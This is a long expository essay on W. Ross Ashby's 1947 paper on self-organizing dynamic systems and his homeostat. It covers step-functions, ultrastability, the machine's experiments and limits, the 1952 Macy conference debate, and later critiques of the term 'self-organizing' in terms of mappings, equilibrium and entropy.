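# W. Ross Ashby's self-organizing machine: the 1947 paper, the homeostat and their use in thinking about AI

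## How can a machine with fixed laws change its own behaviour?

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine in London and worked in mental hospitals from 1930. He developed his theory outside that work. In 1928 he began a journal about the brain, which he kept for the rest of his life. According to his daughter Jill Ashby's *Biography*, the journal had no relation to his daily duties.

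Ashby wanted to explain adaptive behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, sniff at it or walk almost into it, while a grown cat sits where the heat is moderate and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. In his first book, *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain this difference mechanically, without appealing to purpose, consciousness or any special property of living matter. He assumed that the nervous system is determinate, meaning that if it and its surroundings return to the same state, the same behaviour will follow. He knew that atoms are not determinate in this way, but supposed that the working units of the nervous system are too large for this to matter.

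Learning seems odd if the nervous system is deterministic. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell now reacts differently to the same bell, though nobody has operated on its brain. Ashby addressed this difficulty in a four-page paper of 1947, *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*. The nervous system seems to be a machine that obeys fixed laws and yet can reorganize itself. One school of thought insisted on the fixed laws and another on the spontaneous change. Ashby argued that both were right because they were observing different sets of variables. He repeated the argument at greater length in the 1952 book.

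### The terms

Ashby defines a system as a list of variables that an observer has chosen to watch, each of which could be shown by a pointer on a dial. The system is distinct from the physical object, which has endlessly many variables. The system's state is the set of readings at one moment.

A system is *state-determined* (Ashby's word in 1952 was "absolute") if its present state fixes its next state, no matter how it reached the present one. Ashby illustrates the test with two recordings of a pair of variables. Both recordings pass through x = 0, y = 2.0, but a tenth of a second later one reads 0.2 and 2.1 and the other 0.1 and 1.8. The same state led to two different ones, so the pair fails the test. The result depends on which variables are chosen as much as on the object. A pendulum's angle and velocity together are state-determined, but its angle alone is not, because a pendulum at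 the bottom of its swing may be moving either way. An experimenter whose chosen variables fail usually suspects that one is missing and looks for it.

The *field* of a system is the set of paths that its variables would follow from every possible starting state. Ashby uses *organization* to mean the rule by which the present state leads to the next, rather than the layout of parts that the word suggests in ordinary speech. In a note in *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex*, a second paper from the same year, Ashby (1947) says that the paths make up the field and the field defines the organization.

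If a system took one path from some state on Monday and a different path from the same state on Tuesday, it would not be state-determined. The field of a state-determined system therefore never changes, and neither does its organization. Taken literally, these definitions mean that such a system cannot reorganize.

Ashby's answer relies on *step-functions*, variables that stay constant for a time and then jump to another value, as the electrical resistance of a fuse does when the fuse blows. Real jumps take a little time, but Ashby lets an observer treat a change as instantaneous if it is very fast compared with everything else under study. A *critical state* is a state of the system at which a step-function jumps, such as the current that blows the fuse.

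The jump can be reversible, and it need not be a breakdown. Ashby's physiological example is the bladder after an injury to the spinal cord. The bladder fills until its volume passes an upper limit. A nerve centre then switches on and empties it until the volume reaches a lower limit, when the centre switches off and the bladder begins to fill again.

Suppose an observer leaves a variable off the list. If it is relevant and changes all the time, the rest of the system becomes unpredictable. If it never changes, the rest stays predictable. If it is a step-function, the remaining variables follow one perfectly predictable pattern until it jumps to a new value, and then they follow another.

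### The argument

Ashby works this through with a weight on a strand of elastic. The weight has mass m, and the strand pulls back with a force of k for each centimetre of stretch until, at a length X, it breaks. Write x for the distance of the weight below the point where the strand is slack, v for its velocity and g for the acceleration of gravity. While the strand holds,

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = g − (k/m)x.

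Once it has broken, k is zero and

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = g.

While the strand is intact, a gently released weight bobs up and down, and the system's paths are closed loops around a resting point. If the weight is released from high enough, it stretches the strand to X and breaks it. After that the weight falls, even from positions and velocities at which it used to bob. Someone who records only x and v finds one regular field before the break and another after it, and nothing in that record distinguishes the moment of change.

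The oddity disappears once k is counted as a variable. The system then has three variables and one field, which stays the same before, during and after the break. This field can be pictured as two flat sheets. The paths are loops on the sheet where the strand is whole, and they all fall on the sheet where it is broken and k is zero. Every point beyond x = X on the whole-strand sheet is a critical state, from which the path crosses to the other sheet.

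The general case has the same shape. Ashby calls the variables that the observer watches the *main variables*. In the full list, step-functions included, each state has exactly one successor. The main variables alone can show as many fields as there are combinations of values of the hidden step-functions. That number grows quickly. Twenty two-valued switches already allow about a million fields, and in October 1942, in one of the journal summaries collected at ashby.info, Ashby worked out that 35 would supply ten new organizations every second for a human lifetime. (Two to the power 35 is about 34 billion; seventy years at ten a second needs about 22 billion.)

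Simple arithmetic can show the same thing. The following machine is invented for illustration and is not Ashby's. It holds a number x and a switch that starts in the off position. At each step, if x is above 10, the switch goes on and stays on. Then x doubles if the switch is off and halves if it is on. Starting from 3:

| Step | x | Switch at this step's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | off |
| 1 | 6 | off |
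| 2 | 12 | off |
| 3 | 6 | on |
| 4 | 3 | on |
| 5 | 1.5 | on |

An observer who sees only x sees the machine double numbers at first and later halve them. The number 6 leads to 12 the first time and to 3 the second, so x alone is not state-determined, and the machine seems to have reorganized itself. If the observer can also see the switch, the rule in the paragraph above covers the whole run, because "6 with the switch off" and "6 with the switch on" are different states, each with one successor. The critical states are those with the switch off and x above 10.

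The two schools can both keep their views, because an organism can be determinate when all its variables are counted and still seem spontaneous to someone who sees only some of them. Ashby remarks that the question of whether a machine can be both would be contradictory if a single person asked it. But the reorganization exists only relative to a list of variables, so a critic could fairly object that nothing has *really* reorganized. Ashby himself said much the same in 1962.

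The argument also gives no reason why a change should be for the better. A machine that switches from doubling to halving has not learned anything. In September 1941 Ashby had already noted in his journal that sudden changes of this kind are not enough by themselves to produce adaptation or intelligence.

### From changed behaviour back to hidden switches

Ashby argues that a machine with step-functions can appear to reorganize itself. He also argues the converse, that an isolated machine showing several regular ways of behaving must contain step-functions.

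The proof starts with a period during which one field lasts. Any hidden variable that moves during this period cannot be affecting the main variables, because otherwise they would not keep to one rule. Every hidden variable that does affect them must therefore be constant. Since the machine is isolated, the field can change only if one of the variables that had been constant changes. That variable is a step-function, because it stays constant and then jumps.

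This argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its conditions. Ashby assumes that each field lasts for a finite time and then changes instantly to the next. The theorem does not apply if the hidden variables drift slowly and the behaviour changes gradually, as seems to happen in much ordinary learning. The machine must also be isolated. Ashby points out that if an unseen person kept breaking and replacing the elastic, the weight would show the same two fields. Nobody could tell from the record of x and v alone whether the machine or a person had caused the switch.

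### What was new in 1947

The term "self-organizing" is older than Ashby. Immanuel Kant described a living thing as a self-organizing being in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). The idea that ordinary laws of nature might produce order unaided is older still. In *Self-Organization* (1997), the statistician Cosma Shalizi traces it to Descartes, and he also notes that the philosopher A. N. Whitehead referred in passing to the "self-organisation of society" in 1927. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (1999), Shalizi credits Ashby's four-page paper only with the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print. *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex*, which also appeared in 1947 and has the word in its subtitle, perhaps shares that credit.

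Some references name a later source, a 1954 paper on computer simulation by Farley and Clark. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* repeats this attribution from the preface to a 1962 volume. Shalizi notes that Farley and Clark cite Ashby, so the attribution cannot be right.

The argument was about six years old when it reached print. On 22 July 1941 Ashby wrote in his journal that when a field alters because a variable has passed some value, one may describe this as a change of organization or, preferably, write larger equations in which the organization is constant. On 13 August he wrote that "A break is a change of organisation." The same entry distinguishes changes the experimenter imposes from changes that arise inside the machine, which count as breaks "if we ignore the cause". With that qualification, whether an internal change is a break already depends on what the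 observer leaves out. In October he added that a system able to alter its own organization must contain step-functions, which is the converse claim in outline. He had tried to publish the theory earlier, and in February 1943 he recorded that he had submitted it for the third time.

### Does every machine settle down?

Shalizi describes the four-page 1947 paper as showing how organization can appear to change when some variables are step-functions of the others, and he mentions no law of equilibrium in it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby cites the paper at the end of his mathematical chapter on step-functions, directly after the converse theorem. A common account, in which the paper claims that every deterministic system moves by itself towards equilibrium, seems to confuse it with another paper.

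The sweeping claim that "every determinate system goes to equilibrium" dates from the 1960s. This best-known wording comes from Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), in the passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces. Shalizi quotes an earlier version from the summary of the second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960), and objects that some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states without settling. The titles of the 1947 and 1962 papers differ by little more than the word "dynamic", which probably explains why they are confused.

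Ashby's own first edition contains a counterexample to the unqualified claim. It considers the equations dx/dt = −x + ay and dy/dt = x − y + 1, with a held fixed, so the law doesn't change and the system is state-determined. The system has a stable resting point when a is 0 but none when a is 1, because adding the two equations then shows that x + y grows at a constant rate for ever.

Ashby makes a more careful argument about equilibrium in his other 1947 paper, *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex*. He argues that *if* the cortex can reorganize itself many times, states of equilibrium must accumulate, because critical states drive the system out of some fields and not others. Suppose that in a proportion p of fields the system's path never meets a critical state. A system with a single field has a chance p of being on such a path, however long it runs. A system that changes field whenever it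 meets a critical state gets another chance with each new field, and it stops changing once its path no longer meets one. If the fields are drawn independently, the chance that it has stopped by the m-th field is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at one in ten, that is 65 per cent after ten fields and over 99 per cent after fifty.

Ashby's notes to the paper give the conditions: p must not be zero, and the number of reorganizations must grow without limit as time passes. He had no measurement showing that the cortex meets the second condition, and assumed unlimited variability "in the absence of any reason to the contrary". The environment's variables may change freely, but a single change in the rule by which it responds would destroy an equilibrium already reached. Ashby says the system can still settle if the changes are regular and among a finite set of environments, but the whole argument ceases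 to apply if the environment's organization changes irregularly.

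## How did the homeostat find stability, and where did it fail?

A machine that changes its field whenever it meets a critical state will probably settle eventually on a field that avoids such states, but that field need not be a good one for an animal. An animal has some quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits if it is to survive. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby calls these its *essential variables* and places the critical states a little inside their limits, so that the nervous system changes only when the animal is heading for danger.

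### Ultrastability

Ashby calls a system *ultrastable* if it is state-determined and has so many step-functions that their number can be treated as unlimited. The system has two loops. In the first, the main variables act on each other continuously, along the paths of the current field. The second acts only when a path reaches a critical state. A step-function then jumps, and the main variables continue from their current values under a new field. The new field is random and may well be worse than the old one. The field at which the changes stop is the *terminal field*.

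Ashby works through an example with two main variables and a region surrounded by critical states. The first two fields each carry the system to a critical state, which changes the field. The third field contains a resting point, but the path from the system's current position leads out of the region, so the field changes again. A usable field can therefore be lost because of where the system was when the field appeared. Under the fourth field, the path leads to a resting point and the changes stop.

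Terminal fields are almost always stable, but Ashby admits that one can invent odd ones that avoid the critical states without being stable. In practice, he relies on small random knocks to get rid of them. A knock is much more likely to push a system into a critical state if the system rests close to one.

An automatic pilot shows how ultrastability differs from ordinary stability. Correctly connected, it answers a roll to the right by rolling the aeroplane to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the same device makes every roll worse until the aeroplane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first, but when the roll reached a critical state, the pilot's settings would change, and they would keep changing until one brought the aeroplane level. Di Paolo's (2006) lecture slides describe such a system as a regulator for one type of disturbance,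 here gusts, that can reorganize itself to deal with another, here the reversed connection. However, each wrong setting would make the real aeroplane roll and lose height, so it could crash before the pilot found a suitable one.

### The machine

Ashby built a machine to test this reasoning. According to *Historia y Epistemología de la cibernética temprana* (Venturelli, 2016), he finished it in 1948 at Barnwood House, the hospital where he worked. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) recounts that he had no formal funding and used military surplus, including Royal Air Force switchgear for bomb control.

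The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage it picks up depends on which way the magnet points. A valve circuit turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from its central position. The current passes through coils that turn the magnets of the other three units, and it can also act on the unit's own magnet.

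Each connection has a strength and a polarity, which decides the direction of the push. Each of the four units has four inputs, so there are thirty-two settings, and an operator can fix them all by hand. Under some combinations the magnets move to the centre and return to it if someone pushes them away, while under others they swing outwards faster and faster.

A stepping switch, or *uniselector*, in each unit makes the machine ultrastable. It has twenty-five positions, and Ashby took the values wired into them from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's uniselector moves to its next position. The uniselector keeps moving, one step every two or three seconds, until the magnet returns. The four switches together allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Trying them all, at one every two and a half seconds, would take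 about eleven days.

Ashby chose the values at random. Once he had wired them in, the positions of the four magnets and four switches together determined everything that happened next.

### What it did

The simplest run used a single unit that fed its output back into itself. The unit was stable at first, and when Ashby pushed the magnet aside, the magnet returned to the centre. He then reversed the polarity of the connection. The magnet ran away past the critical angle, the uniselector took one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the polarity again, three settings failed and the fourth worked.

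In a test with two units, Ashby reversed the first unit's effect on the second by hand. The uniselector then reached a setting that reversed the second unit's effect on the first, which compensated for his change.

Ashby thought of the glass-fibre test after he had built the machine, so he could not have prepared the machine for it, as a sceptic might suspect he had for these runs, which only undo a reversal. He connected three units, let them settle, and joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. The system became unstable, the uniselectors stepped, and it settled again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. Nobody had put any information about a fibre into the machine. It had kept those settings because they were stable under the conditions at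 the time.

In another run Ashby acted as an animal trainer. He pushed the magnet of unit 1 and watched unit 2. If unit 2 moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing the magnet of unit 3 to an extreme position, past its critical angle. Unit 2 moved the same way on the first two tests, and he punished the machine both times. On the third, fourth and fifth tests, unit 2 moved the opposite way.

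Punishment here is mechanical. Any setting that produced the forbidden response led, through the trainer, to a critical state, and so did not last. Ashby, as the trainer, followed a fixed rule, so he was one more part of the system, and an apparatus could have replaced him. A sheet of glass can also act as the trainer. Ashby cites a pike that struck its nose on a glass partition each time it dashed at minnows on the other side.

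### What sets the goal

The homeostat's magnets come to rest near the centre because the critical states lie on either side of it. Moving the critical states changes where the machine settles. If they enclose the values from 15 to 20 instead of 0 to 5, the terminal field will hold the variable between 15 and 20.

The goal can also change while the critical states stay put. Ashby imagines an ultrastable system that keeps its input between 0 and 10 and is connected to some outside quantity a. Suppose the connection delivers the number 5a − 20. The input stays within its limits only if

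0 ≤ 5a − 20 ≤ 10, that is, 4 ≤ a ≤ 6,

so the system will change its settings until it holds a within one unit of 5. If the connection delivers 5a + 5 instead, the same condition gives −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, and the system will hold a within one unit of 0. Nothing inside it has been redesigned. It regulates the signal it receives, and a only through the signal.

Ashby gives the example of a mobile machine that moves towards bright light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) reports that simulations support the idea of a light-seeking homeostat on wheels. With a red filter over its light sensor, Ashby's machine would move towards red places, and with a green filter, towards green ones. If a device converts heat into light before the signal arrives, the machine will move towards warm places, and reversing the conversion will send it to cold ones. Whoever controls the connection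 between the sensor and the surroundings can therefore set the machine's goal.

A goal can be very simple to change even when the behaviour that reaches it is complicated. Ashby suggests that a sex hormone, merely by being present or absent, could switch a mammal between two elaborate patterns of behaviour, because the complexity is in the nervous system the hormone acts on.

### Is this how animals learn?

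One of Ashby's examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal studied by the zoologist H. S. Jennings. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine particles at it, the animal at first did nothing. Then it bent aside, briefly reversed the current of water at its mouth, contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam off. Jennings had seen that aimless changes can lead to adaptation if something rejects the bad ones. Ashby believed he had found the physical reason they are rejected.

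Ashby's proof that organisms *must* be ultrastable starts from the theorem that an isolated machine with several regular ways of behaving contains step-functions. It then assumes that animals adapt by trial and error, strictly defined. The animal makes trials only while something irritates it, each trial lasts for a time, and each new trial differs from the last but does not tend to be better. Anyone who doubts that animals search this blindly can reject the conclusion without disputing the logic. Ashby also concedes that there is almost no direct evidence of step-functions in living tissue, though he suggests candidates, including closed loops of nerve cells that are either silent or fully active.

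The blindness of the search troubled Ashby's audience when he presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics, in New York on 20 March 1952. In the discussion, which Malapi-Nelson quotes at length, the engineer Julian Bigelow said that the machine "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what." The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that even simple animals search as the uniselectors do. Henry Quastler, a physician, suggested that Ashby would surely not claim that organisms find favourable conditions only by random search. Ashby replied, "I don't know of any other way an organism can do it."

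Bigelow also asked what finding an equilibrium by chance had to do with learning. He said that if you keep banging a box with a hole in the bottom, a ball bearing inside will eventually fall through, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned. Ashby argued that we say an animal has learned when it behaves differently afterwards, as the homeostat does. That definition is weak, since the box also meets it. The logician Walter Pitts thought the homeostat "a bit better than that", and one reason to agree is that if someone changes the conditions, the homeostat searches again until it reaches a setting that suits the new ones.

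It is hard to judge how hostile the meeting was. Venturelli describes a very sceptical reception and, following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, says Pitts was among those who asked sarcastically whether random search was the best an organism could do. But in the exchanges that Malapi-Nelson prints, Pitts accepts the homeostat as a learning device. Ashby called the presentation "highly successful" in his diary.

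The diary also records that Bigelow insisted random searching has no advantage over systematic searching. The difference is small if one setting in n is good and a failed trial gives no hint about where it lies. A search that never repeats a setting then takes about n/2 trials on average, and a random one takes n. To be much faster, a search must use information from partly successful trials, which the homeostat cannot do.

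### Where it failed

Ashby devotes a chapter to the machine's weaknesses. If the critical states are in the wrong place relative to the essential variables, the machine may settle on the wrong goal, or do nothing while an essential variable approaches its limit. Ashby compares this with a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

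The homeostat also handles sudden dangers poorly. If one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them away from the centre, nothing would go wrong as they drifted towards it, so no uniselector would move until the spring had gone off. The timing of trials can also cause failure. A good setting needs a few seconds to bring the magnets back, so a machine that changes settings too quickly will discard it, while one that changes too slowly will leave a bad setting in place long enough to do harm. The homeostat also finds stability less easily in environments with many interlinked variables than in those with a few separate ones.

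Ashby counted these failures in the machine's favour because he wanted to copy the brain, and animals are also harmed by tasteless poisons, well-made traps and badly timed changes of mind. This argument is weaker than he made it sound, since a thermostat also cannot respond to a danger it doesn't detect, and that is not evidence that it resembles a brain.

Ashby admitted that the homeostat falls short of animals in two ways. First, it never partly succeeds. In the single-unit run, three settings were useless and the fourth was completely right, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Second, it loses its earlier adaptations. If it adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to start again when the first returns, while a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

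A single setting can sometimes be stable in two environments. Ashby tested this by reversing one connection from time to time while the machine ran. The second uniselector position happened to be stable with the connection either way round, so later reversals caused no more steps. Such a setting is rarely found by chance when there are more than two environments.

### The time a search takes

Ashby had praised ultrastability for how little a designer needs to specify. He estimated that stabilizing an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables takes at least a thousand correct adjustments, while an ultrastable one needs about six general rules. The machine then has to use trial and error to find the settings that the designer didn't specify.

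Suppose that each new field has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the chances are independent. A field then has a one-in-a-hundred chance of suiting two environments and a chance of 1 in 10^N of suiting N. The average wait grows in proportion. If one environment takes a second, N environments take

t = 10^N / 10 seconds.

Three environments take 100 seconds, while twenty take 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3.2 billion centuries. This assumes that the environments are independent, which is pessimistic, since a way of walking that suits one field probably suits the next. But even if the estimate were a billion times too high, the wait would still be about three centuries.

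Making the machine bigger raises the same difficulty. Ashby asked whether a homeostat of a hundred units could adapt, and then considered the ten billion nerve cells that he attributed to the human brain. He concluded that the brain would have no chance of adapting if it had to wait for one field that stabilized all its cells at once. Yet infants become competent adults within twenty years.

### Parts that adapt separately

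Ashby got around this problem by dropping the assumption that everything affects everything else. He compares three arrangements of N variables, where each variable has a chance p of becoming stable in any second. In the first, all the variables must become stable in the same second. In the second, they become stable one after another, each starting when the previous one has finished. In the third, each becomes stable independently of the others. He takes N as 1,000 and p as ½.

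| Arrangement | Formula for the average time | Time printed in the 1952 book | Time the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1/p^N | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| In succession | N/p | about 8 minutes | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| Independently | 1/p | about half a second | 2 seconds |

The two shorter times in the book are wrong. They result from multiplying by a half where the formulas divide by it. The last formula also gives only the average wait for one variable, and the slowest of a thousand takes longer. About half of the variables still unstable become stable each second, so it takes ten seconds to get from a thousand down to one, and the average wait for the whole set is about 11 seconds. Ashby makes a similar mistake in his illustration with car number plates. To see ten passing cars in a row whose last digits run from 0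 to 9 in order, one would wait for about ten billion cars. If other cars may come in between, Ashby says about fifty are enough, but each digit takes ten cars on average, which makes a hundred.

None of this changes his conclusion, because half an hour and eleven seconds are both negligible compared with 10²⁹¹ centuries. In the two fast arrangements, a variable that has become stable stays stable while the others go on searching, whereas the slow one has to start over even if 999 variables succeed and only one fails.

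A collection of separate ultrastable parts also avoids the two failures that animals do not share. It can be partly adapted, and it keeps its earlier adaptations while it acquires new ones. Ashby found a living example in the sea anemone. If one side of its mouth is fed meat alternately with filter paper soaked in meat juice, the anemone learns to refuse the paper on that side after about eight or ten trials, but it has to learn this again from scratch on the other side.

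But the parts of a brain cannot be completely separate. When an animal chews, whether a movement of the tongue is right depends on what the teeth are doing. Ashby therefore wanted parts that are connected at some times and independent at others. To achieve this, he used a variable that stays constant for a while and then changes again. While it is constant, it transmits no change, so the parts on either side of it can adapt separately. Ashby (1956) noted in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that he had proved that the learning parts must be separated in this way, and that his proof was better than the book's.

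The remedy depends on the environment, because the environment's variables are part of the system that has to become stable. At the Macy conference, Ashby said that common environments consist of parts that are separable for a time, though never permanently. Malapi-Nelson reports that Bigelow answered that the real world contains little of that kind. In *Adaptation in the multistable system*, in the 1960 edition of the book, Ashby still distinguishes environments whose parts affect each other strongly from those whose parts affect each other little, and remarks that he can dismiss the strongly connected kind briefly. A search by parts has least to offer in strongly connected environments, because a change that suits one part is likely to upset the others.

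## Why did Ashby later call "self-organizing" a confused term?

Ashby used "self-organizing" in the titles of both his 1947 papers, and by May 1959 the term was common enough for a symposium on self-organizing systems in Chicago. He turned against it in 1962 in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, his paper for the volume of a University of Illinois symposium. He argued that no system can correctly be called self-organizing, and recommended letting the term die out because he thought it perpetuated a confused way of thinking.

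### Two meanings

People use "self-organizing" for two kinds of change, and Ashby objected to only one. The first is that separate parts become connected. The nerve cells of an embryo, for instance, hardly affect each other at first and later grow connections. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby as calling this "self-connecting" and "perfectly straightforward". Parts can easily become connected under a fixed law.

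People also use "self-organizing" to mean that a bad organization turns into a good one, as when a kitten that walks into fires becomes a cat that stays away from them. Berrisford quotes Ashby as writing, "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense."

Part of the confusion comes from the word "good". Ashby held that no organization is good in itself, only for some purpose and in some environment. The settings that the homeostat found in the glass-fibre test, for instance, were good only while the fibre was in place. Whether a machine has improved its organization therefore depends on its surroundings and on the standard used to judge it. Ashby set the homeostat's standard himself when he decided where the critical states should be.

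### The argument about mappings

Ashby's main argument doesn't depend on what counts as good organization. Let f be the mapping that gives each of a system's states its successor. Ashby calls f the system's organization, so a system that reorganizes itself would have to replace f with another mapping, g, entirely through its own workings.

Suppose that the replacement depends on the state. The system follows f while its state lies in some region A and follows g everywhere else. Then define a mapping h:

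h(s) = f(s) if s is in A, and h(s) = g(s) if it is not.

This mapping never changes and gives every state one successor. The system was following h all along, and f described only part of its behaviour.

If the state doesn't determine which mapping applies, something else, x, must do so. The successor of s is then f(s, x). When x changes, the rule for s does change, but x lies outside S, so the system has not organized *itself*.

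One can reply by counting x as part of the system. The state is then the pair (s, x), and if the enlarged system is determinate, a single mapping, as fixed as h was, gives each pair its successor.

In the doubling-and-halving machine, s is the number and x is the switch, so the change of rule comes from outside the number. If the switch is counted as part of the machine, one unchanging rule covers the whole run.

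Ashby allows only that S can appear to organize itself when it is coupled to another machine. The homeostat's magnets seem to reorganize themselves because the uniselectors change the connections between them. Jeffrey Goldstein reads it the same way in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, attributing the homeostat's new behaviour to random resetting at an upper level rather than to an inborn tendency to change.

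Berrisford draws a stronger conclusion, that reorganizing a system takes a distinct, higher process. For example, two tennis players who want new rules must stop the match, agree on the change and start again. That may be sound advice for organizations, but Ashby's argument doesn't establish it. The argument requires only that the list of variables include whatever causes the reorganization. The homeostat's magnets and uniselectors also act on each other, so neither part simply controls the other.

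### Did Ashby change his mind?

Ashby changed his advice more than his theory. In 1947 he had already argued that whether a machine changes its organization depends on which variables the observer chooses. He still accepted describing machines as changing their organization, as long as people said which variables they were watching. In 1962 he used the same point to argue that people should stop describing machines that way.

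People kept using the term. In *Self-Organization*, Shalizi reports that a search of a dissertation index for words beginning "self-organ" found four dissertations from before 1970 and 593 from 1991–2000.

The likely reason is that few of these writers meant what Ashby had refuted. Shalizi makes this reply to Ashby's argument about mappings in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Someone who says that a crystal or a flock of starlings organizes itself means that its *state* went from disorderly to orderly, not that the laws governing it changed. Ashby's argument does not refute this claim about states, and he defends a version of it in much of the rest of his paper.

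### Equilibrium as selection

Ashby argues that order needs no special cause. In a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he starts from the premise that systems in general go to equilibrium. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system moving toward one passes from a larger number of states to a smaller number. It rejects the states it leaves and retains those it stays in. Ashby therefore holds that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection," contrary to the common claim that a machine cannot select.

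His example is a computer whose memory is filled with random digits from 0 to 9. The machine repeatedly takes two digits, multiplies them, and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. If it takes 7 and 4, the product is 28, so an 8 replaces the 7. A product is odd only when both digits are odd, so even digits gradually replace odd ones. Among the even digits, a zero never changes, and any digit multiplied by it becomes zero too.

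The speed is easy to work out if the store is very large and every digit is multiplied by a randomly chosen partner in each round. After n rounds, each digit is the last digit of a product of 2ⁿ of the original digits. It is odd only if all of those were odd, and it is zero if at least one was even and at least one was 0 or 5.

| Round | Odd digits | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
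| 2 | 6.3% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 97% |

Nobody designed the machine to favor zeros, but an observer who knew nothing of arithmetic might say that the zeros were well adapted to their world and had driven out their competitors. Ashby thinks this is just what adaptation is. He concludes that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their environments.

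The summary of the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, which Shalizi reprints, sketches the steps from something as simple as a zero to an organism. If a system can reach equilibrium locally, it will form parts that resist disturbance, and the components of each part will be coordinated in defending it. Forms that produce copies of themselves are especially resistant. If the disturbances differ from one generation to the next but stay constant within each, the most resistant forms are those born with a mechanism for learning. Each step is plausible for a system whose possible states include such forms. But selection can only keep forms that occur, and the digit store will never produce anything more interesting than a zero.

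### Systems that do not select

The digit store also shows that the thesis depends on different states turning into the same state. Suppose the machine adds the two digits instead of multiplying them, and again keeps only the last digit. Subtraction can then undo every step, so the same step can never turn two different stores into the same store. The machine keeps changing state, but the number of states it might be in never falls. A store with any digit other than zero can never become all zeros, and a random store stays random. This machine therefore selects nothing, although it is as determinate as Ashby's.

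Multiplication selects because it merges states. Both 3 × 0 and 7 × 0 give 0, so the result doesn't show which digit was there before. Ashby needs laws that merge states, but some laws keep distinct states distinct, as addition does. The laws of frictionless motion are of this second kind, and Shalizi's examples of chaotic systems that never settle come from them. Shalizi still thinks Ashby's idea has merit, and would like to rework the theory with "attractor" in place of "equilibrium". An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches and then stays within, even if it keeps moving there. The change would bring in many systems that never come to rest, but not the frictionless ones, which have no attractors.

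### Order and the environment

Ashby himself had a definition of self-organization that the argument about mappings does not touch. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes it from a handout of 1961. A system shows self-organization if its behaviour becomes more redundant the longer the record of it grows. The usual formula for redundancy is

R = 1 − H/H_max,

where H, the entropy, is the average uncertainty about the system's state and H_max is the largest value H could have. For a digit that is equally likely to be any of ten, H and H_max are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and R is 0. When every digit is certain to be zero, H is 0 and R is 1. On this measure, Ashby's digit store organizes itself completely.

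Redundancy can rise because H falls or because H_max grows. Ashby counted only a fall in H, since H_max grows only if someone redefines the system to have more states. His caution makes sense, because if an observer allows for a hundred possible values instead of ten, H_max doubles and R goes from 0 to ½, although the digits are as random as before.

In *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments* (1960), a version of his address to the Chicago symposium, the physicist Heinz von Foerster also cast doubt on the idea of a system that organizes itself, but for a physical reason. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system cannot fall. If one part becomes more orderly, its surroundings must become less so by at least as much. P2P Foundation's *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environment* summarizes his conclusion that self-organizing systems do not exist in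 isolation and need an environment from which to draw energy and order.

Von Foerster is often said, for example in Principia Cybernetica Web's entry on the term, to have shown that only organisms and their environments *taken together* organize themselves. That wording is odd, because if the two together form a closed system, their total entropy cannot fall. The organism gains order by increasing the entropy of its environment. The same entry says that Ashby, too, came to apply the term to organism and environment together. This fits his remark, quoted by Berrisford, that the "self" must be enlarged to include the outside agent. But Ashby enlarged the system to include whatever changes its rule, whereas von Foerster was accounting for the entropy that the organism adds to its environment.

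The second law also applies more narrowly than this argument may suggest. Shalizi (1996), in *Is the Primordial Soup Done Yet?*, points out that it covers only the entropy connected with heat. Other kinds of entropy can fall freely if a system's rules allow it, as the entropy of the digits does in Ashby's program, although a real computer running the program would give off heat.

### Measuring organization

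If self-organization means that a system becomes more organized, there has to be a way to measure how organized it is. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2018) describes falling entropy as one common measure of increasing organization. Shalizi tested it in 1996 on cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. In one that looked like noise, entropy stayed within a thousandth of its maximum. In another, where each cell copied the majority around it and large patches formed, entropy dropped steeply. Both results match how the patterns look. But in a third, which produces long bands of colour that roll across the grid, entropy fell sharply while most of the cells became inactive. It then rose slowly as the bands spread, so by this measure the automaton was becoming less organized while its pattern was growing.

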